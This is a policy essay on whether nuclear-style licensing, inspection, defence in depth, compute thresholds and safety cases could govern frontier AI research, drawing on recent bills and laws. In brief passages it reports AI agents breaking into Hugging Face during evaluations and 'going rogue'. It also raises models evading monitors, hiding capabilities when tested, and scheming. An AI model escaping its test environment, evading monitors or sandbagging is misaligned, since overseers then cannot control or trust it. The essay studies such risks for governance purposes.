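# How far safety regulation in nuclear power and other high-hazard industries can be applied to AI research

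## High-hazard regulation and the research field it would govern

High-hazard industries are those in which a single failure can cause mass harm, such as nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and offshore oil. Governments regulate them more tightly than other businesses. The strictest rules bar a company from starting a dangerous activity until it has shown a public authority how it will control the danger. Researchers, legislators and some AI executives have proposed applying parts of this regulation to artificial intelligence, especially to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.

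In October 2026, David Robinson presented a version of the idea to a wide audience in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay for The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned after three and a half years at the company. Reuters reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) that he had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models.

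In the extracts reprinted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He argues that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. His main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). He wants laboratories to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with redundant safeguards and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He also writes that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*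 (2026) quotes his summary that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

High-hazard industries sometimes learn by trial and error. Aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes, which was possible because a crash destroys only one or two aircraft and the rest of the fleet keeps flying. Robinson's argument therefore depends on the further claim that the damage from AI failures has no such limit, or that the limit is rising. The Hugging Face incident better supports the claim that the limit is rising, since a break-in at a company's computers is still far from mass harm.

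OpenAI disputes the charge of carelessness. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had recently cancelled its latest model over problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced ones, as The News International reported in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), but the decision to stop was OpenAI's alone.

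Robinson wants the debate to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside the companies, but he also concludes that stronger outside incentives for safety are a large part of the answer. He leaves fairly open what those incentives would be. High-hazard regulation is the most developed set of such incentives, which is a reason to examine each part of it.

### The parts of the regulation

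The operator is the organisation that runs the hazardous activity and bears legal responsibility for its safety. The regulator is a public body with the power to set rules, grant or refuse permission, inspect and punish. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates civil reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration regulates civil aircraft. Both agencies check the safety work that operators carry out.

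Before work starts, the operator needs a licence, which the regulator can refuse, attach conditions to or later withdraw. To get one, the operator bears the burden of proving that the design is safe. Once the plant is running, the regulator inspects it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. Operators must also report incidents, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), because serious accidents are too rare for an industry to learn enough from them alone. Under peer oversight, operators also assess one another. They know the work well and have a selfish reason to worry about the weakest among them, since one accident can turn the public against them all. Liability law determines who pays after harm has occurred. In the nuclear industry, it often makes the operator solely liable, caps the amount,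 and requires insurance or a government guarantee to cover it.

Licensing, inspection and incident reporting depend on one another. A regulator that licenses a plant but never inspects it must rely on what the operator says, and one that collects incident reports but cannot change the licence can do little in response.

A prescriptive rule specifies what the operator must do, while a goal-setting rule specifies a result and leaves the operator to show how it will achieve it. American certification rules for airliners include both kinds. One provision specifies the number and types of emergency exits an aircraft needs for a given number of seats. Another requires the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 seats to show that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency, but leaves the cabin layout largely to the manufacturer. Prescriptive rules are easy to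 check, but whoever writes them must already know what good practice is, which is difficult in AI. Goal-setting rules leave room for new designs, but somebody must be able to measure the result, which is also difficult in AI.

Much of this regulation rests on defence in depth, the design principle of placing several safeguards in series so that no single failure causes an accident. If each of three safeguards fails once in every hundred times it is needed, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a common cause disables all three once in a thousand times, the combined failure rate is about one in a thousand, and adding the second and third safeguards reduces failures about tenfold instead of ten-thousandfold. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators,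 and three reactors melted down.

This is the part of the regulation that Robinson most wants AI companies to copy, and OpenAI's reply to him reads like a list of such layers. According to Bot Mutiny, the company is tightening security in its research and testing environments, training models to carry out tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring. It is hard to say whether these layers would fail independently. A model capable enough to escape its test environment may also be capable enough to evade the monitor, in which case its capability would be a common cause of both failures.

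### Why a research field is a different object

High-hazard industries repeat the same operations. An airline flies the same routes thousands of times in a few types of aircraft, and reactor staff want each day to resemble the last, so that any departure from the normal is a warning. Research exists to produce departures from the normal. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes Robinson, who blames the recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Research groups hire people for these qualities, which are faults in a control room.

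The field also has three layers, and a rule that suits one may be useless or harmful in another. Knowledge consists of papers, algorithms and what researchers carry in their heads. Experiments are mainly training runs, in which computers adjust the many numerical weights of a model on large amounts of data, together with the tests that follow. Operation covers release to the public and also internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. (A developer, here, is a company or laboratory that trains AI models.)

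Nuclear energy passed through these layers more or less one at a time. Chemists in Berlin published the evidence for fission in January 1939. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started up beneath the stands of a Chicago football field in December 1942, at first produced about half a watt. Calder Hall, the English power station that began supplying the public grid in 1956, was a very different machine that took years of further design and construction. When the stages are separated like this, a regulator can leave the papers alone, apply some controls to a small research reactor, and apply much stricter ones to a power station.

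In AI, one training run can be both the experiment and the finished product. Researchers study the resulting file of weights to find out what they have made, and the company can deploy the same file, with no construction stage in between at which an inspector could intervene. This makes it hard to decide when to license a model. A regulator who decides before training must judge a model that does not exist yet and whose abilities are uncertain. A regulator who decides at release has the evidence but is too late to prevent earlier failures. Constantin describes the failure Robinson points to as OpenAI's inability to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

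Research can still be regulated. Drug companies need permission before they try a new compound on people, and they move from a few volunteers to many as the evidence accumulates. This way of licensing experiments works tolerably well. But a drug company chooses how many people to enrol in a trial and can stop giving them the drug, whereas an AI agent that leaves its test environment exposes people to risk who never agreed to take part.

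AI research also differs from a chemical works in how many people want it to go faster. Companies expect profits from a technology with uses in almost every trade. Armed forces expect an advantage over their rivals, or fear that their rivals will get one. Doctors and scientists hope for earlier diagnoses and new medicines, so a delay may lead to deaths as well as financial losses. A rule for AI has to withstand pressure from all three groups. Nuclear power faces a similar problem, with a long argument over how much its safety rules add to the price of electricity.

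### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

Robinson's comparison is part of a wider literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. To be included, a work had to engage with an actual nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. These criteria exclude loose comparisons between AI and the atom bomb. They probably also bias the sample towards writers who find the comparison useful, since those who think it worthless have less reason to work through a nuclear case and base recommendations on it.

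The works fall into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The historical studies in the first group concern the knowledge layer. Grace (2015) examined Leó Szilárd's attempts to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that they had limited or ambiguous success. Ord (2022) examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas in AI would leak to rivals even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. If that is right, rules that restrict knowledge will briefly delay its spread at best, and regulators would do better to focus on experiments and operation. The security and institutional groups deal largely with deterrence, arms control and proposals for international control of atomic energy.

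Domestic safety regulation, the area closest to Robinson's proposal, is the newest. Hatz discusses seven works, all from 2024 or 2025. They recommend, among other things, that developers set acceptable levels of risk in advance and show that they stay below them, that a single outside body oversee each model from development to use, and that developers define reportable incidents in advance. Hatz calls these works "quite optimistic". Their optimism rests on the record of older industries, because there was hardly any record of AI regulation to examine at the time.

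However, the reviewed works repeatedly list differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder to monitor than nuclear material. It advances faster and less predictably. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology at the start. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one. And no event has yet produced shared alarm about AI like that which followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Several of these are differences from nuclear weapons rather than from nuclear power. For example, private firms own reactors and airlines, and regulators still oversee both.

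Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction to rivalry over AI. It can also supply warnings, by showing that a successful nuclear policy would fail in AI. And the boldness of some early nuclear proposals makes equally bold ones for AI easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a way of thinking, but it does not justify applying a mechanism from one field to the other. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would require close similarity. Whether licensing or inspection would work on AI research therefore depends on similarity, but only in the respects on which those mechanisms rely.

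### The conditions for transfer

The conditions for transfer are the facts about an industry that a regulatory mechanism relies on, and that must also hold for AI research if the mechanism is to work there. There are six, each a matter of degree: the regulator can locate the hazard, someone can measure it, engineers can predict how safeguards will fail, the operators are few and known, stopping one operator does not merely move the hazard to another, and practitioners agree on good practice. Four of them follow from the differences that Hatz collects. The other two, measurement and displacement of the hazard, come from asking what a proof of safety and an order to stop are supposed to achieve.

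Nuclear inspectors can visit a reactor's site and detect its radioactive fuel. AI has a partial equivalent in the advanced chips on which developers train models. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz covers, point out that chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, but that they give off no radiation and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Baker (2023) is more hopeful, and argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on the chips and develop the methods early. Once agents act across the internet, however, inspectors would need to trace what the agents do as well as locate the hardware. Reactor operators seldom have to search hard to find out what their plant has been doing, but in October 2026 OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of records for unintended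 activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, as Bot Mutiny also reported.

Goal-setting rules and requirements to prove safety depend the most on measurement. An aircraft manufacturer can time an evacuation, but Robinson, who oversaw the reports in which OpenAI published its safety findings, calls the AI industry's measures of how well systems match human values "coarse". If someone who oversaw these reports thinks so, a regulator cannot expect a numerical limit based on such measures to mean much.

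Measuring how an AI system behaves now may not show how it will fail later. Reactor engineers have decades of failure rates for pumps and valves, and reactor designs change slowly, whereas a new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked. The forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is by a physicist who worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The physicist thinks that the people who have been working since 2022 towards the kind of specifications used in such engineering for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities) are wasting their time. But the physicist sees some truth in the call for engineering discipline, and criticises OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI on that ground.

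A regulator can know every operator only if there are few of them. Few companies train frontier models because of the expense, so this is the easiest condition to meet at the training stage. It becomes harder to meet once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model.

A regulator can shut a reactor without making any other reactor more dangerous, but when an AI developer stops, its rivals still have their models and may gain its customers and some of its staff. The companies seem to see it this way too. Constantin notes that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has called for the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed the plan. A company is reluctant to stop alone because it would lose ground to its rivals, which a joint slowdown avoids.

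Practitioners can agree on what competent work requires without agreeing on how large the danger is. The works in Hatz's review mostly refer to agreement about the danger when they contrast AI with the years after Hiroshima. Regulators can manage without that agreement to a surprising extent. People have argued for decades over whether nuclear power is worth its risks, but engineers on both sides would agree that a reactor needs a reliable way to remove heat after shutdown. A prescriptive rule can rest on that narrower agreement. AI researchers would need a comparable list of steps that even those who doubt the larger dangers regard as ordinary competent work.

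## Licences and thresholds: who is covered and who may proceed

Whether a nuclear project needs a licence depends on something physical. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to build or run a reactor, or to hold fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), without a federal licence. In Britain, the licence covers a named site. In both countries, a company comes under the regulator while its reactor is still being designed, and nobody has to work out how dangerous the reactor is to know that it needs permission.

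The traditional American procedure for licensing a nuclear plant has two main steps. The company first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction permit. It files a preliminary safety analysis report covering the site's earthquake and flood risks, the people living nearby, the proposed design and the accidents the design must withstand. It adds an environmental report and evidence that it has the money and skill for the job. The Commission's staff question the application, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside engineers and scientists, gives a separate opinion before the Commission decides. Until then the company may clear and excavate the site, but it may not lay the foundations of any building that matters to safety.

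As the plant nears completion, the company files a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant as built and the limits within which it will run. The company may not load fuel until it has an operating licence. Operators then raise the power in steps and test the plant at each one. The Commission has sometimes issued licences for no more than 5 per cent of full power. British regulators have a more general power to name stages of construction or commissioning that the operator may not pass without their consent. A newer American route merges the construction permit and the operating licence into one decision, but the Commission must still confirm before fuel loading that the company built what it promised.

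Refusals are rare. In January 2022 the Commission turned down Oklo, a start-up with a small reactor of unusual design, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the systems meant to prevent them. The Commission refused the application without finding that the reactor was dangerous, and Oklo remained free to apply again.

Governments can also loosen this control without repealing it. Patteson (2026), in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, reported on a House bill that would reduce the Advisory Committee's role in approving new reactors. A standard from the federal Department of Energy (DOE, 2025) sets out how the department can authorise some new reactors itself, using the minimum requirements necessary for safety. This process should help the applicant get a Commission licence later. The department also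 promotes nuclear power, and Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated reactors.

### How licensing treats research

For research reactors, the Atomic Energy Act directs the Commission to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that will protect the public and still permit varied research. About thirty such reactors operate in the United States, mostly at universities. A research reactor faces a fuller review if it produces more than 10 megawatts of heat, roughly a three-hundredth of what a large power reactor produces.

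A university sets out in advance the limits its reactor will stay within, and may then run new experiments inside them without seeking approval for each one. It needs the Commission's approval only if an experiment would breach those limits or make an accident more than minimally more likely. The licence therefore covers a range of experiments, most of which nobody had thought of when the Commission granted it.

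In aviation, an experimental airworthiness certificate also lets a manufacturer fly a design that has not yet met the safety standards for airliners, but the aircraft may not carry paying passengers, must at first stay inside an assigned test area, and needs special authorisation to fly over crowded places. American chemicals law requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it manufactures a new substance, and the agency must reach a decision on the risk before production starts. Small quantities made only for research are exempt if a technically qualified person supervises the work.

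Research on dangerous pathogens is not exempt when it is small in scale. An American laboratory that wants to keep one of the listed agents, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the government and submit its staff to federal background checks. Some experiments need separate approval, including those that would make an agent resistant to the drugs doctors use against it. Small scale is a good reason to exempt chemical research, because an accident with a new solvent is roughly limited by the amount in the bottle. It is a poor reason to exempt virology, because a virus can multiply after it escapes.

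Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, surveyed these research regimes, along with those for drugs and medical devices, to see what they offer for internal deployment. They gave most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered closest to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. Those regimes often restrict who inside the organisation may have access to the hazard. The Hugging Face break-in supports the comparison with pathogens. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI explains that it happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations, while the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities. The company had not released the models, so a licence required only at release would not have applied.

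### What the AI laws require

None of the three best-known AI laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model, deploys it internally or releases it.

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and secure the weights. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to enforce them by fining a provider, restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal. But these powers apply to models already on the market, and the Act expressly excludes research, testing and development before that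 point. A model that a company uses only for internal processes may never count as being on the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also summarise for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Of the requirements in the three laws, this comes closest to supervising internal deployment.

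New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed forbade developers to release a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law's coverage and duties close to those of California's law. Even under the original ban, the developer would have been the first to judge its own model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the Californian and European duties as sharing information and keeping documents, which is a fair description of everything a developer must do before release.

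Whether a law covers work inside the laboratory can depend on how it defines "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed American and European legal texts, and found that in most of them the word could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. A developer's lawyers would presumably argue for the narrower reading, and a court might agree. Britain has no comparable statute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in British law, including the lack of controls on training and internal deployment, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

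### Bills that borrow from the nuclear regulators

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would have the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, test advanced AI for nuclear dangers, but it would not create a licensing system. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced the bill on 27 July 2026, and it went to the House science committee (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026). According to the sponsors' announcement, the national laboratories would check whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their guardrails or behave deceptively (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). The department would report to Congress within a year and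 then annually, for seven years in all.

The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes help towards building a nuclear weapon, loss of control over nuclear material or facilities, a foreign adversary's access to such systems, and AI scheming that involves them (Deseret News, 2026). It would not cover an AI that broke into a hospital's computers. Jacobs calls the measures "common-sense guardrails", while Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News "That's not putting guardrails on it" and described the programme as research. Caprio's description fits better, because developers would have to open their models to testers but nobody would gain the power to refuse permission.

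Coverage under the ATOMIC Act depends on size. The sponsors' announcement puts the threshold at $2 billion invested in AI over the previous five years, and Deseret News reports that very heavy use of computing can also trigger coverage.

An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, goes further. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that stayed out could not lawfully deploy its model, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The ban resembles a licensing requirement but depends only on taking part, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the model did very badly in the tests. The bill defines deployment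 as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", which rules out the broader reading that Stix and colleagues found elsewhere. The duty to take part would still begin as soon as a company took steps to start a training run.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American policy document of November 2026, borrows a different nuclear practice, the grading of hazards. It proposes that the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would verify the safeguards.

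The document cites two precedents for its scale, the Energy Department's hazard categories and biosafety levels. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories by how far harm from an accident could reach: beyond the site, across the site, or only the immediate area. For most facilities other than reactors, staff determine the category by checking the quantity of each radioactive substance against a table. Biosafety levels, which run from one to four, rest more on judgement about how an organism spreads, how badly it harms people and whether a treatment exists. An AI scale would have to resemble the biosafety levels, because no table converts a quantity into a level of danger from a model. Microbiologists could also draw on long experience of laboratory infections, which would be hard to match in a six-month drafting process. The framework leaves open who could forbid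 a training run or a civilian release if a model were rated at the top of the scale.

### Computing power as the trigger

A compute threshold is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material as a trigger for regulation. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so the rule can apply before the model exists. Large training runs need expensive hardware that is hard to hide. The regulator can also decide whom to supervise without measuring danger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10^26 operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remains in use.

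But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Taken literally, California's definition does not count the models below that figure as frontier models, so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to them. Anthropic itself would still be covered if it had ever trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

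Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need

- 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, and
- 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two.

The first figure is below California's threshold but above Europe's, and the second is below both. The computation needed for a given AI ability falls below Europe's threshold after about fifteen months. By contrast, a bare sphere of plutonium-239 still needs a mass of about 10 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, as it did in 1945. If that mass had shrunk as fast as the computation, 46 grams would have been enough after three years.

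The sixfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that such estimates combine the trend in capabilities with data on the computation used for different models, then statistically separate the improvement due to more computation from that due to better software. The data on computation are partly outsiders' guesses, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude. If these overestimates have grown over time, software accounts for more of the improvement, and efficiency is rising faster than estimated. Gains may also vary a good deal around the average, since a technique that helps a large model may do little for a small one. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the computation needed for the same ability would fall below the European threshold in about two years.

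Lowering the threshold every year would keep the same abilities covered, but it would also bring in many more developers. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $140 million, which only a rich company can pay, but a run of 2.8 × 10^24 costs about $4 million. Many start-ups and some universities could afford that. A regulator that began with a handful of applicants would have hundreds, and would lose the advantage of dealing with a few known operators. How quickly the threshold can be lowered depends on the procedure for amending it. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can also cover a model below the threshold by designating it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a vote of both houses of Congress for any new definition, so a year's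 delay could leave the threshold six times too high.

A company's size is easier to verify and harder to engineer around. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would aim frontier regulation at large developers instead of at models or their uses, and legislators have taken up the idea. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down, uses the same figure, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Revenue is an odd measure of danger, though, because a laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, as Quartz (2026) describes it, addresses this gap by covering developers that train models with more than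 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

A size threshold also misses small companies that copy large ones. Asked about this, Caprio gave the example of DeepSeek, saying the Chinese developer had built its model by putting millions of questions to American models and learning from the answers. Caprio replied that testing the large developers would in effect test the small ones too. That holds for some abilities, but much less for safeguards. A copy may pick up the original's knowledge of chemistry without its refusals of dangerous requests, and the copy's owner can train away any it does learn.

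Regulators ultimately care about what a model can do, and developers already set thresholds based on capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in the safety policies of twelve companies, which promise new safeguards when a model can do some specified dangerous thing. But staff can test for a capability only once a model exists, and a model that can tell it is being tested may hide what it can do. Regulators therefore cannot use a capability threshold alone to decide who must apply for permission to train.

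Under nuclear regulation, anyone who possesses regulated material needs a licence, and the hazard determines how strict the licence requirements are. An AI law could likewise use size or spending to identify developers in advance, and test their models to decide which safeguards they need. Anthropic has suggested a mixed definition of this kind that combines evaluation results, computation, cost, revenue and research spending, with an exemption for start-ups.

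### Who can refuse today

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself. It deserves some credit for giving up a product it could have sold, but a less scrupulous management could have released the model and faced few consequences. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but lets the developer change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

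The federal government can now, in effect, veto the release of frontier AI models without publishing its criteria. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The White House completed an officially voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses an application, it gives written reasons, which the applicant can challenge in court. If the criteria are unpublished, an AI developer whose model is held back cannot easily know what to fix, and the public cannot tell whether the government stopped the right models.

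Several bills would replace this arrangement with a statutory one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws. By December there were three more bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and none would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act a full licensing regime, since a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model, and they add that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive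 of the three. Under its July text, published in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), the government would instead license the outside bodies that assess very large developers.

### The argument over licensing

The best reason to license AI development is that some mistakes in it cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and fining it afterwards does not undo the release. Licensing also moves the decision away from people who profit from going ahead. Companies that hold back would lose less ground to domestic rivals, since the same rule would bind those rivals too, though not developers abroad. Given what the White House is already doing, AI development may end up being licensed even without a statute.

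A licence has to apply before release if it is to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. It is difficult to judge a model before it exists, but a regulator could approve its development in stages, as in nuclear commissioning. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so the regulator could approve a run up to a stated amount of computation, require tests of the copy saved at that point, and then allow the next stage. Once training ended, staff could use the model first on computers cut off from the internet and only later with wider access. The method is weaker for AI than for reactors, because a model's abilities may jump between one test and the next, while a reactor at 5 per cent of full power behaves much as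 physicists expect. Even so, it would have required someone outside OpenAI to decide, after the company trained its agents, whether it could test them with reduced safeguards.

Critics reply that licences protect the companies that already have them. In a study of how to secure frontier AI that draws on the nuclear, chemical and other industries, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small firms. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is 4 per cent of a year's revenue for a company earning $500 million, but twice the yearly revenue of a company earning $10 million. Anthropic, one of the firms a licence would protect, has proposed giving the government power to block releases. This is awkward for supporters of licensing, although the proposal exempts the small competitors that a self-serving rule would burden.

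Exempting small developers answers most of this objection for now, since hardly any of them can afford to train a frontier model. It becomes a weaker answer each year because the computation needed for a given ability is falling. More small developers will therefore reach abilities that once justified a licence, and legislators will have to choose between burdening them and exempting them. The research-reactor licence suggests a compromise. A small laboratory could get a cheap, standard permit to experiment freely within fixed limits, such as using isolated computers and not publishing the weights, and would need a full review only to go beyond those limits.

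The objection about open research is harder to answer. A licence can cover one act of publication by a known company, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill expressly counts the release of an open-source model as deployment. But it cannot control the people who later download and modify the model. None of these bills would license papers and algorithms, and there are good reasons not to. Scientists need them, American courts would probably treat a ban on publishing them as censorship, and the history of fission research suggests that secrecy would be unlikely to last. Yet published methods help make the next model cheaper to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to progress in algorithms, so if licensing leaves algorithms out, as it probably must, more and more of what it was meant to control will become possible without a licence. Supporters can reasonably answer that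 a few rich developers will still produce the most capable models at any given time, and that a licence would give everyone else some time to prepare before the same abilities became cheap. On Ho and colleagues' figures, that could be a year or two.

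## Safety cases and risk calculations: showing that an activity is safe enough

An applicant for a nuclear licence must prove that the plant will be safe. For a long time, regulators judged this mainly by comparing designs with fixed rules, such as a minimum thickness for a steel vessel. A company could follow every rule without asking what might go wrong with the plant as a whole. An operator that has to make a safety case must ask that question, because a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting.

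Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that the method became more widely used after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that design rules let companies avoid fully examining their own systems. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, cars, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that now use it.

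### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors published by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a safety case as a set of claims, the arguments that support them, and the evidence behind the arguments. One claim might be that the fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal running and in any fault the designers anticipate. To support it, the operator might argue that the metal tubes around the fuel stay intact below a certain temperature, and that the cooling system will keep them below that temperature in every fault on a list. The evidence would include calculations, experiments on the tubes and records from similar plants. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the case, for instance by naming a fault missing from the list.

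The case also produces rules for running the plant. If it depends on two pumps being available, the operator must not run the reactor while one of them is under repair. The first version of the case, written early in the design, is mostly a statement of intent. The operator adds detail before construction and again before start-up, then keeps the case up to date and normally reviews all of it at least every ten years.

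The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes Britain's nuclear safety regime as non-prescriptive, with the onus on the operator. A site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and ONR can withhold permission if the case does not persuade its inspectors. Even if the risk is low, British law requires the operator to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking any further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This leaves much to the inspectors' judgement, and a regulator under political pressure can accept a weak argument more easily than it can overlook a broken rule.

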